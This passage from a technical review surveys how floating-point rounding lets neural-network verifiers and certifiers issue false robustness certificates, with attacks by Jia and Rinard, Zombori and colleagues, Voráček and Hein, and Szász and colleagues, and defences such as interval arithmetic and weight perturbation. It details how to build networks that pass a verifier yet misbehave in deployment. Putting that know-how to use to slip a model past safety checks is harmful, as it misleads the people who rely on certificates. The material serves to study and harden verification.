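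The experiment shows that someone who can choose the input can obtain a false certificate for a network that other people trained in good faith. It does not suggest that certificates for ordinary test images are often false, because a darkened image at the very edge of certification is unlikely to occur by chance.

### Why a slightly larger radius is not enough

An obvious remedy is to prove robustness over a slightly larger region than one claims, for instance at 0.1 when claiming only 0.09999. This would probably have stopped many of the attacks above, because the rounding noise in those networks is so small. Jia and Rinard reject it as a general solution because nobody knows how large the margin must be. At the time, no complete verifier that computed in floating point had a guaranteed limit on its own error.

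The necessary allowance also depends on the network. Other researchers had seen MIPVerify return NaN ("not a number") for pruned networks, which have some weights removed, and a small allowance can't correct that. Requiring the margin to exceed a fixed threshold has a similar weakness, because an adversary who chooses the weights can multiply all the scores by a large constant, which also enlarges the rounding errors.

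Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier needs a proven limit on the rounding errors in both its own computation and the network's, and they call such a limit extremely challenging to obtain. They also suggest restricting the network's values to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes the errors.

### A verifier that merges layers

False certificates are harder to obtain from CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It computes linear bounds on each neuron's output, which are usually looser than necessary. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because it could not establish such a small margin. Jia and Rinard had to choose the network as well as the input to make CROWN issue a false certificate.

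Their second attack uses a common shortcut. If every ReLU in a layer stays on throughout the region, the ReLUs have no effect there, and a verifier can merge the layer with the next one:

W_2(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)z + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)

The two sides are equal in real arithmetic but round differently. The deployed network computes the left side, while the verifier uses the right side to save time.

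Jia and Rinard built a small network with random weights and two output scores. One score is always 10^-7. The other comes from a ReLU neuron whose bias they set to the largest value that keeps the neuron off for every input in the region. In exact arithmetic, this second score is therefore always 0, and the class with the score of 10^-7 wins. CROWN proved this and certified the network. In the deployed network, a rounding error only slightly above 10^-7 is enough to turn the neuron on and change the class. They found inputs that changed the class in this way on all five PyTorch implementations.

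### A solver that loses a 1

In both of those attacks, the exact margin was close to zero. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) obtained false certificates for networks with large margins. It also attacked MIPVerify and used sums like 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, in which float64 rounding drops the 1.

Their smallest network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and sorts it into two classes. For x up to one half, one of its neurons computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a weight of at least 2^54. The exact result is 1. For larger x the neuron's output drops to 0, and this difference determines the class. The deployed network adds the 1 after the two large terms cancel, so it gets the right answer. If a program adds the 1 before they cancel, the 1 is lost to rounding. The neuron's output then appears to be 0 for every x, and the whole input range appears to belong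 to one class.

The deployed network agrees with the exact network here, and the error is in the solver. The network and the solver both use float64, but the solver rearranges the problem with its own, often proprietary, techniques, so an outsider can't easily tell the order in which it adds. MIPVerify certified something false about the exact network, so it was not even theoretically sound.

Zombori and colleagues tested 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, each with 500 random values of another weight. They used MIPVerify to check whether the class was the same over the whole input range, running it with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 networks with each solver.

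The researchers also built this arithmetic into an MNIST classifier. Every test image then had an input within 0.05 of it that the classifier labelled differently, so the true error rate for a radius of 0.1 was 100 per cent. MIPVerify reported 4.38 per cent, the same as for the unmodified classifier. The researchers also tried two ordinary attack programs, which search for counterexamples without trying to prove that none exist. One found the added behaviour in more than 30 per cent of attempts and the other in more than 90 per cent, but the researchers could also build a version that both programs missed.

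Preliminary tests on four other verifiers gave mixed results:

- ReluVal, which uses a form of interval arithmetic, gave the right answer for the small network. Its code could not process the MNIST classifier. Zombori and colleagues noticed several unreliable steps in the code and thought that a different attack might succeed.
- Neurify wrongly declared all 1,000 MNIST examples safe. Some of its bounds were infinite or NaN, so a programming mistake may have contributed.
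- Nnenum wrongly declared 180 of 980 examples safe and could not decide the other 800.
- RefinePoly wrongly declared 33 of 980 examples safe and could not decide the rest. It combines DeepPoly, a method that its designers describe as sound for floating point, with a mixed-integer solver.

### Perturbing the weights as a defence

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight by a tiny random proportion before verification, for instance by up to one part in a billion. For ω = 2^54, this changes each large term by up to about 18 million, so the terms no longer cancel and it no longer matters whether rounding removes the 1.

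Half the time, the remainder is positive. The neuron then has a large output for x below one half, so the perturbed network keeps the suspicious behaviour and the verifier can detect it. The other half of the time, the remainder is negative and the neuron is off for every input. This removes the suspicious behaviour from the perturbed network, so the verifier detects nothing, although the original network still has it.

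Such changes barely affect an ordinary network. The MNIST classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11 per cent and its verified error rate at 4.38 per cent. When the researchers perturbed the modified classifier and kept a version that still had the added behaviour, MIPVerify detected that behaviour for 98.3 per cent of test images. The detection rate was lower with larger perturbations, at 91.03 per cent for one part in a million and 75.85 per cent for one part in a thousand.

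A single random perturbation has only an even chance of leaving the behaviour in place for the verifier to find, so the researchers suggest repeating the test with new perturbations. The chance that ten independent perturbations would all switch the behaviour off is about one in a thousand. Another option is to approve and deploy the perturbed network itself, so that it doesn't matter if the perturbation has removed the behaviour.

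This defence works against one attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks exist. They also doubt that running the verifier in higher precision than the network would help for long, because an adversary could then design a network that relies on a rounding error the verifier does not make. They think a reliable verifier must model every detail of the implementation, including the order of operations.

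### Certified radii that are too large

Some certifiers calculate a radius for each input and guarantee that no smaller change alters the class. Rounding can make this radius too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied the simplest case, a linear classifier that checks the sign of w · x + b. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

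In real arithmetic, this radius R is sound and complete, because the class never changes within it but can change just beyond it. A computer has to round the dot product, the length of w and the quotient. If the computed radius is larger than R, the shell between the two can contain inputs of the other class.

To find them, the researchers moved from x towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried thousands of nearby perturbations, changing each coordinate by at most two floating-point steps. General-purpose attack programs do not search this finely. In one MNIST example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had a length of 333.6087764918924.

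At this scale, rounding also affects the measured length of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. Their weak threat model computes the length in ordinary floating point, which may round it down. Their strong threat model uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the true length, and that bound must not exceed the certified radius.

For random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time in the weak model and 5 per cent in the strong one. The weak rate levels off at 50 per cent because the computed radius is too large about half the time and too small the other half. The researchers also trained 45 linear classifiers to separate pairs of MNIST digits. The attack found violations for 44 of them in the weak model, with success rates of up to 23.24 per cent, and for 11 in the strong model, with rates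 of up to 0.16 per cent. Most of the violations in the weak model may come from how the distance was measured, but those in the strong model are true violations of the guarantee.

Jin and colleagues also tested verifiers for neural networks. They moved an image towards another class in steps of 10^-5 until its label changed, then used the verifier to check whether the original image was robust at exactly that distance. β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, or 2.6 per cent. A mixed-integer verifier using Gurobi wrongly certified 16 per cent of 9,671 images for an ordinarily trained network, and 61 per cent of 8,406 for a network whose hidden layers had only positive weights. These tests used only the weak model, so they do not distinguish the verifier's errors from errors in the measured distance.

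Jin and colleagues consider their attack stronger than Jia and Rinard's because it used unaltered test images. But they could choose a radius to suit each image, whereas Jia and Rinard kept the radius fixed and adjusted the image. Both attacks need a case close to the boundary.

Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not solve the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very small weights and a very large bias, for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000. They could attack such classifiers even after subtracting 0.1. The relative error in that example is tiny because the radius is more than 10^16, but reducing each radius by a small percentage fails when the terms of w · x + b nearly cancel, since the rounding error can then be as large as the result. They recommend computing the radius in interval arithmetic and using the interval's lower limit.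 This reduced the attack success rate for the random linear classifiers to zero in both threat models.

Underflow can have an even larger effect on a certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a certifier that compares the margin with L × ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. For networks with very small weights, floating-point imprecision made the program compute L = 0, so any positive margin passed the test, however large ε was. Calculating a vector's length can produce such a zero because it squares each entry, and in float32 the square of any number with magnitude below about 2.6 × 10^-23 underflows to 0.

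An adversary can drive L to zero while keeping the network accurate, because dividing all the weights of one ReLU layer by a large constant and multiplying those of the next by the same constant leaves the exact function unchanged. Tobler and colleagues also found two ordinary programming mistakes in the same certifier, one of which caused their most striking result, 8,682 false certificates on MNIST. Their own certifier, which avoids the rounding problem, is the exact-fraction program that Murray builds on.

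### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is a way of certifying networks that are too large for most verifiers. It starts with a base classifier F and adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel of the input. The smoothed classifier returns the class that F gives most often to such noisy copies. If F returns this class with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same class to every input within

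R = σΦ^-1(p)

where Φ^-1 is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability function. In practice the certifier estimates p from many samples, often 100,000, and accepts a small probability, such as 0.1 per cent, that the certificate is wrong.

The theorem holds for any classifier F, because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap so much that no classifier can reliably tell which image a copy came from. So if F nearly always gives one class to copies of the first image, it must also give that class to most copies of the second.

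Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found that rounding can undermine this argument, because a floating-point sum preserves traces of the numbers that went into it. Take a pixel value a = 210/255, or about 0.82. Their base classifier subtracts a from its input x, adds a back and checks whether the result is exactly x:

F(x) = 1 if (x − a) + a = x in floating point, and 0 otherwise

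In real arithmetic F would always return 1, but in floating point the result depends on the last digits of x. Numbers close to zero can have much finer digits than 0.82 does, and subtracting 0.82 rounds these digits away. An x made by adding noise to 0 therefore often fails the test, while an x made by adding noise to a passes because it never had those finer digits.

With σ = 0.5, F returned 1 for almost all noisy copies of a and for 46 per cent of the noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore puts a in class 1 and 0 in class 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although 0 is only 0.82 away. With a tighter statistical estimate of p, the certified radius was 1.9.

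An image contains thousands of such clues. Voráček and Hein found that for most pixel values, there is another value at most 2/255 away that could not have produced at least 1 per cent of the original's noisy copies. If 1,536 pixel values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, are changed to such values, the probability that a noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the altered one is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10^-7. Even 100,000 noisy copies of the original will probably include none that the altered image could have produced. Without further assumptions about F, samples around the original therefore provide almost no information about the altered image.

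This was used to construct a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Randomized smoothing certified every image at a radius of 3, but each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Standard linear and ReLU layers can carry out the comparisons in this construction.

Voráček and Hein had to design these classifiers specially and found no comparable failure in ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues had reported attacks on smoothed classifiers with success rates of up to 21.11 per cent, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. They point out that a smoothed classifier's output is an estimate from random samples, so someone who tries many perturbations will eventually see the wrong class by chance. Jin and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. In the test with the highest success rate, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 reduced that rate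 from 21.11 to 4.79 per cent, and rounding errors would not shrink in that way.

Voráček and Hein propose a sound version of smoothing that never adds noise in floating point. Its base classifier first rounds each noisy pixel to a multiple of 1/255, so a rounded pixel can take only a limited number of values. The program calculates the probability of each value in advance with high precision, then draws the rounded values directly using random 64-bit integers. For the example above, this procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

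On ordinary image classifiers, the sound and standard procedures certified almost the same share of images at every radius. The sound procedure took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard one. That speed requires reusing the same noise for every image, and with fresh noise the time rises to 31.7 seconds. The method also relies on pixel values coming from a fixed set. For inputs that can be any real number, it is either slower or certifies slightly smaller radii.

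A very similar failure had occurred in data privacy ten years earlier. Differential privacy adds random noise to a database's answers so that nobody can tell from an answer whether a particular person's record is in the database. The proof requires every answer that is possible with the record to be possible without it, and about equally likely. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the usual noise does not meet this requirement in float64. The program generates the noise by taking a logarithm, whose rounded results skip many floating-point numbers, so which noisy answers are possible depends on the true answer.

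In one setting, the theory allowed an answer to change an observer's confidence by about one part in a million, but in nearly 40 per cent of cases a single answer completely ruled out one of two possible databases. All four general-purpose privacy systems that Mironov examined were vulnerable, and Mironov reconstructed an 18,000-record database from one of them with fewer than 1,000 queries. Rounding the noise before adding it does not prevent the attack, because the true answer still shifts all the possible results. Mironov instead rounds the sum of the answer and the noise to a coarse grid, which makes the possible results the same for both databases.

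### Where the rounding occurs and what the adversary controls

The failures in neural-network certificates differ in which computation does the harmful rounding, and in how much the adversary has to control:

| Failure | Where the rounding occurs | What the adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, MIPVerify | The deployed network, with some error in the solver | The input |
| Jia and Rinard, CROWN | The deployed network, which computes layers that the verifier merges | The network and the input |
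| Zombori and colleagues | The solver | The network |
| Jin and colleagues, linear classifiers | The calculation of the radius and, in the weak model, of the distance | The input |
| Tobler and colleagues | The calculation of the Lipschitz constant | The weights |
| Voráček and Hein | The addition of noise to the input | The base classifier |

Which remedy can work depends on where the rounding happens. Exact or interval arithmetic in the verifier would keep the solver from losing the 1, and would correct the radius and the Lipschitz constant. It would not account for rounding in the deployed network, and Murray found false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' certifier. Fixing randomized smoothing requires changing the classifier itself, because the noise is part of what it computes.

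How wrong a certificate can be depends on what the adversary controls. An adversary who controls only the input has to find a case the verifier barely certifies, and the true safe radius is then usually just below the claimed one. An adversary who designs the network can make the error much larger. In Zombori and colleagues' small network, half of the certified region belonged to the other class, and Voráček and Hein's classifier had certified radii at least three times too large.

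An adversary may also control the software that runs the network. Zombori and colleagues assume that the network's creator decides the order of addition after certification. Szász and colleagues later studied networks that react to the environment in which they run. Zombori and colleagues and Voráček and Hein were concerned about official safety certification, where the company seeking the certificate supplies the network and may know the test images in advance.

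## Does interval arithmetic make a verifier sound?

Some of the false certificates above came from rounding errors in the verifier's calculations. Interval arithmetic accounts for these errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so it can make a verifier theoretically sound. The certificates are guaranteed to hold for the deployed network only if the intervals also account for the number format and order of operations that network uses.

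### Bounding a small layer by hand

The rules for adding and subtracting intervals are:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c rounded down, b + d rounded up]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d rounded down, b − c rounded up]

To multiply two intervals, the program multiplies each limit of one by each limit of the other. It keeps the smallest of the four products, rounded down, and the largest, rounded up. IEEE-754 provides modes for rounding down and up, so the program can get these limits without knowing the exact result.

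Take the toy format with three significand bits, which contains 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and 2.5, and multiples of 0.125 between 0.5 and 1. A layer has two inputs, z_1 between 1.25 and 1.5 and z_2 between 0.625 and 0.75, and two neurons:

p = ReLU(1.25 z_1 − z_2 − 1)

q = ReLU(z_1 + z_2)

The calculation for p has four steps:

- The product 1.25 z_1 lies between 1.5625 and 1.875. Neither number is in the format, so the interval is [1.5, 2].
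- Subtracting z_2 gives 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and 2 − 0.625 = 1.375. The upper limit rounds up, so the interval is [0.75, 1.5].
- Subtracting 1 gives [−0.25, 0.5] without any rounding.
- ReLU replaces the negative part with zero, which leaves [0, 0.5].

The exact limits for q are 1.875 and 2.25, which round outward to [1.75, 2.5]. The next layer takes [0, 0.5] and [1.75, 2.5] as inputs.

In exact arithmetic, the maximum of p is 0.25, reached at z_1 = 1.5 and z_2 = 0.625. A machine that rounds to nearest in this format returns 0.5 for the same inputs, because 1.875 and 1.375 are both ties that round up. The interval [0, 0.5] contains both results because the verifier followed the same steps as the machine. Computing the exact range of p would have given [0, 0.25], which is correct for the exact network but excludes the deployed network's output of 0.5.

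### Why plain intervals grow too wide

An interval records the range of one number but not how that number relates to others. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x, even though x − x is always 0. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* (Miné, 2004) describes the same problem in the analysis of aircraft software. In one example, a program follows an input between −128 and 128 but changes its output by at most 16 per step. The output always stays between −128 and 128, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies within 128 + 16n of zero after n steps. For a long enough run, the analysis therefore warns of an overflow that can't happen.

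In a neural network the excess width builds up from layer to layer, because neurons in the same layer share their inputs. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network. Its inputs x_1 and x_2 lie between −1 and 1:

a = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), b = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

c = ReLU(a + b), d = ReLU(a − b)

score of class 1 = c + d + 1, score of class 2 = d

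The margin of class 1 is c + 1, which is at least 1, so the network is robust over the whole region. Plain intervals do not establish this. They give [0, 2] for both a and b, and therefore [0, 4] for a + b, although a and b cannot both be 2 (if a is 2, both inputs are 1, so b is 0). The scores get the intervals [1, 7] and [0, 2], and subtracting these gives [−1, 7] for the margin. The lower limit is negative because the subtraction ignores that both scores contain the same d.

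Zonotopes keep track of such relations. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier that writes every value as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols ε_1, ε_2 and so on, each between −1 and 1. Several neurons can share a symbol. Here x_1 = ε_1 and x_2 = ε_2, so the sum of (x_1 + x_2) and (x_1 − x_2) is 2ε_1. Its range is [−2, 2], whereas plain intervals give [−4, 4].

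ReLU bends at zero, so a zonotope can't represent it exactly when its input x may have either sign. If x ranges from l to u, DeepZ encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram of the smallest possible area. This adds a new symbol:

ReLU(x) = λx + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

For a and b, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both one half. Adding the two expressions gives a + b = 1 + ε_1 + ε_3/2 + ε_4/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit has improved from 4 to 3, but the lower limit is worse because the parallelogram includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. However, d now cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other, and the margin is [0.25, 4], which is enough for a certificate.

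DeepPoly, the verifier in the 2019 paper, gives each neuron an ordinary interval and two linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons. For example, two neurons a and b might have the bounds 0 ≤ a ≤ (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ (x_1 − x_2)/2 + 1. Adding these gives 0 ≤ a + b ≤ x_1 + 2, so a + b is at most 3 when x_1 is at most 1. DeepPoly replaces each neuron by its bounds in this way, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Singh and colleagues call this back-substitution.

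| Method | Range of a + b | Range of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 4] | [−1, 7] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | [0.25, 4] |
| Linear bounds | [0, 3] | [1, 4] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [1, 3] |

ReLU has two natural lower bounds, 0 and its own input. DeepPoly keeps only one, whichever encloses the smaller area, because keeping both would give an expression with k positive coefficients 2^k possible lower bounds after one round of substitution.

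*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the full form of CROWN, which also uses linear bounds, is as precise as DeepPoly. The paper compares GPUPoly, its own version of DeepPoly, with a faster hybrid of CROWN and plain intervals. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, GPUPoly certified 7,291 of 9,844 images and the hybrid certified none. On a network trained with the hybrid method, GPUPoly certified 9,338 of 9,820 images and the hybrid certified 9,332. Training can therefore produce networks for which looser bounds certify nearly as many images as tighter ones.

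### How DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding

Zonotopes and linear bounds have coefficients such as λ, which the verifier also has to round. DeepZ and DeepPoly store each coefficient as an interval with outward rounding, so each bound describes a set of lines. For smooth activations, DeepPoly also checks whether rounding has changed a line's slope so much that it crosses the curve it should bound. If so, it uses a plain interval instead.

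Interval coefficients account for rounding in the verifier's own calculation, but not, by themselves, for rounding in the network. Suppose a float64 network adds 2^53 to a number x between 1 and 1.5 and subtracts 2^53 in the next layer. The network returns 0 when x is 1 and 2 when x is 1.5, because float64 numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart. Back-substitution cancels the two constants first, which skips the rounding after the addition, so its linear bounds are [1, 1.5] and miss both results. Plain interval arithmetic gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2] after the addition and [0, 2] after the subtraction. These bounds are wider because they include that rounding, and they cover both results.

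Miné's remedy treats each floating-point operation as an exact operation plus an error. When the program adds two expressions, the analysis takes the size of every coefficient in both, multiplies it by 2^-23 for float32 or 2^-52 for float64, and widens the result by that much in each direction. It also adds the smallest positive number in the format to cover underflow. The factor is twice the unit roundoff because the rule has to hold for every rounding mode. In the example with 2^53, the term for the first addition alone allows an error of 2 in either direction, so the widened limits include both 0 and 2.

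DeepZ uses error terms from Miné to account for the loss of associativity in floating-point arithmetic. GPUPoly moves every term of every sum to the next floating-point number in the unfavourable direction. Müller and colleagues write that its results cover all rounding modes and all orders of execution. These precautions double the memory GPUPoly needs and more than double the number of operations, but it can still prove the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds.

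Moving each term by one step is not always enough, however. Consider a sum of 2^53 and four ones. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 4, moves 4 and 2^53 down by one step each, and adds them. The total, slightly below 2^53 + 3, rounds down to 2^53 + 2, which becomes the verifier's lower limit. A machine that starts with 2^53 and adds the ones one at a time loses each to rounding and returns 2^53, which is below that limit. With a thousand ones, the machine's result is 998 below the limit.

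Miné's error terms have the same weakness, because they cover rounding only for the order of additions used in the analysis. That was sufficient for aircraft software, where the source code specifies the order, but the definition of a neural network does not specify one.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues turned this observation into a general result, which they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Let f(x; θ) be the output of the exact network, and let L and U be the limits that a verifier computes for a region of inputs. The verifier is theoretically sound if

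L ≤ f(x; θ) ≤ U for every x in the region

and practically sound if

L ≤ y ≤ U for every x in the region and every y in r(x; θ, E)

where r(x; θ, E) is again the set of outputs that the deployed network can produce in environment E. Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, the methods that verifiers currently use to obtain provable theoretical soundness.

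The slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2025) present a counterexample that compares different ways of adding 1, 1 and 2^53 in float64. The exact sum is 2^53 + 2.

| Order of addition | Float64 result | Interval computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

A verifier that adds the ones first obtains an interval containing only the exact answer. But a deployed network that starts with 2^53 returns 2^53, which lies outside that interval. The less accurate calculation in the first row gives an interval wide enough to contain both results.

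Practical soundness does not imply theoretical soundness either. Miné describes intervals that use the program's rounding mode instead of rounding outward. For 2^53 + 1 in float64, rounding to nearest gives the interval [2^53, 2^53], which contains the value the program returns but not the true sum.

#### When intervals are enough

Plain intervals remain practically sound if the deployment always uses one known format and one known order of operations, and the verifier follows both. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the inputs of an operation lie within their intervals, the machine's rounded result lies between the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up. Repeating this argument for every operation covers the whole network. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, includes a proof that an interval evaluator is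 sound for small ReLU networks under explicit rules for float32.

The deterministic kernels now available for language models fix the order of operations, but a verifier's developer still has to find out what that order is and reproduce it. The method's bounds are also as loose as those of plain intervals. Zonotopes and linear bounds are tighter because they rearrange the calculation, but after any rearrangement the calculation no longer matches the machine's step by step.

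Miné notes that an analysis may use a less precise format than the program it analyzes, but not a more precise one. Every float32 number is also a float64 number, so a network run in float64 with the same order of operations can't round past a bound that the verifier has rounded outward to float32. If the formats are reversed, a float64 verifier calculates [1, 1] for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, but a float32 network returns 0.

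The format can also change without the programmer's knowledge. Miné mentions Intel processors that have 80-bit registers and round a number to the requested format only when they move it into memory. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* warns that such a number may be rounded twice, which can make error bounds derived for a single rounding to nearest wrong.

#### Searching through all the orders

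If the order is unknown, a verifier has to allow for every possible order. Three numbers can be grouped in three ways, ten numbers in more than 34 million, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image in more than 10^2000. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. They hypothesize, but have not proved, that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, which would mean that no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP.

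Even if the hypothesis is true, a verifier can be sound without finding the most extreme order. It needs limits that no order can exceed, and an error bound such as γ_n provides these without a search. The hypothesis concerns how tight the limits can be. A verifier with loose limits will fail to certify some networks that are robust in every order.

### Networks that react to their environment

Szász and colleagues also tested whether existing verifiers can be misled. They built MNIST classifiers containing sums whose value depends on the number format or the order of addition, and made the predicted class depend on that value. Such a classifier could be 98.11 per cent accurate in one environment and 0.11 per cent accurate in another. Random guessing among ten digits would be about 10 per cent accurate, so the network was systematically wrong in the second environment.

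The researchers ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four networks, one that reacted to the format and three that reacted to the order. They counted a network as missed if the verifier certified its normal behaviour without detecting the other.

| What the network reacts to | Configurations that missed it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Number format | 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 |
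| Order of addition, middle version | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 |

The three-number example suggests why the order-dependent networks differ. A verifier can detect the hidden behaviour if its bounds happen to include the value that triggers it, as [2^53, 2^53 + 4] would. Whether they do depends on the order in which the verifier adds and on how loose its bounds are. The four configurations that detected the middle version all missed the hardest one, so they did not detect the middle version by modelling the deployment.

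The hardest network would misbehave only under an order of addition that none of the tested environments used, so it is debatable whether a verifier should have to catch it. Under the definition of practical soundness, the answer depends on which orders the environment E includes. If an operator has fixed the hardware and software, and the harmful order cannot occur there, a certificate for that environment is true and rejecting the network would be a false alarm.

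But testing a few environments does not establish which orders are possible. Repeated runs can miss harmful orders, as they did in the GPU experiments by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, and a software update can replace the kernel. A certificate that doesn't specify an environment has to cover every order that might occur, especially if the supplier of the network may be dishonest, so missing the hardest network is a real failure. If a certificate specifies one deterministic kernel, the verifier only has to be right about that kernel.

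The example of the format-dependent network is harder to dispute. People routinely convert models between float64 and float32, and all ten configurations missed the resulting change in behaviour.

All four networks were built to deceive, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinarily trained network has a false certificate for this reason. It does contradict the assumption that outward rounding in the verifier is enough to protect against a dishonest designer.

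### A constraint solver with outward rounding

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot combine intervals with a systematic search. Continuous constraint programming looks for real numbers that satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. Their solver, JET, gives every neuron an interval and treats every operation as an equation. It then adds the opposite of the property to be proved, for instance that a competing class scores at least as high. If some interval becomes empty, no input in the region satisfies all the constraints, and the property holds there.

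JET calculates backwards as well as forwards. For example, given x = y + z and limits on x and z, it derives limits on y. This lets it use the assumption about the scores to tighten intervals in earlier layers where possible. When no interval shrinks further, JET halves the widest input interval and examines the two halves separately. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each region to check for a counterexample. It stops dividing a region once the widest interval is at most 10^-6. If any such region remains and JET has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

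Tsao and Talbot tested JET and four other verifiers on nine problems from the 2025 international verification competition, with a five-minute limit for each. They switched off the attack programs that some verifiers run before attempting a proof. JET found counterexamples for two problems and ran out of time on the other seven. It gave no wrong answers, but it didn't prove any network safe.

Two of the other verifiers gave wrong answers on the problems that JET solved. αβ-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, classified one network as safe on both CPU and GPU, and the other as safe on the CPU. PyRAT classified both as safe on the GPU. It rounds outward on the CPU, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction. Switching the processor between rounding modes slows the CPU version, which ran out of time on both problems and finished only one of the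 nine problems overall.

Tsao and Talbot plausibly attribute the wrong answers to floating-point errors, but the experiment does not separate rounding from other faults in the programs. PyRAT's CPU version might have provided a direct comparison if it had finished. NeuralSAT, which does not account for rounding in a comparable way, solved eight of the nine problems correctly and stopped with a solver error on the last. On a sample this small, JET's results mainly show how much slower its approach currently is. Tsao and Talbot attribute the slowness to the width of plain intervals and the large number of constraints that JET creates when it splits each layer into elementary operations. They plan to replace the intervals with bounds that track dependencies between neurons.

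JET's guarantee also applies only to the exact network, because its constraints are equations between real numbers. When x = y + z, the backward step relies on this equation to compute y by subtracting z from x. If x and z are both 2^24, it gets y = 0 and discards y = 1. But in float32, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so a deployed network with y = 1 also computes x = 2^24. To cover the deployed network, the solver would have to widen x by the largest possible rounding error before subtracting z.

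## What does it cost to cover the network's own rounding?

To cover the deployed network, a verifier must bound the network's rounding errors and subtract that bound from the margins it proves, so it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured this loss for one family of certifiers in a paper from March 2026, revised in November. In float32, the loss was a quarter of a percentage point on handwritten digits, but more than half of all certificates on small colour photographs. In float16, no certificates remained.

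### Certifying with a Lipschitz constant

Murray starts from the certifier by Tobler and colleagues. Within ε of x, the exact network's margin can fall by at most L × ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant, so the certifier approves x if, for every competing class,

margin at x > L × ε

The program computes L from the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so multiplying the norms gives a limit on how much the whole network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The same constants work for every input, so certifying another image takes very little computation. However, L has to hold even where the network's output changes fastest, so the certifier fails to certify many inputs that are robust.

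This argument fails for the deployed network because rounding makes its output jump. Float32 numbers just below one million are 1/16 apart. If a neuron's output is about that large, two inputs only 10^-8 apart can fall on either side of a rounding threshold. The output then changes by 1/16, which is over six million times the change in the input. Because a deployed network has finitely many possible inputs, some constant does bound how fast its output changes, but it would be far too large to be useful for certification. The certifier has to apply L to the exact network and account for rounding separately.

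### False certificates from a formally verified certifier

A Lipschitz certifier underestimates robustness, and the underestimate might have been large enough to cover the network's rounding error. Murray tested this on the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has a machine-checked proof and calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

The first search starts from a test image and uses DeepFool, an attack program, to find a nearby point with a different label. A binary search along the line between the two then finds a certified point and a differently labelled point within its certified radius. Finally, the search moves the certified point outward while the certificate still covers the other point. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three classifiers in float64, float32 and float16, and rechecked them in exact fractions. The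 classifiers were for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

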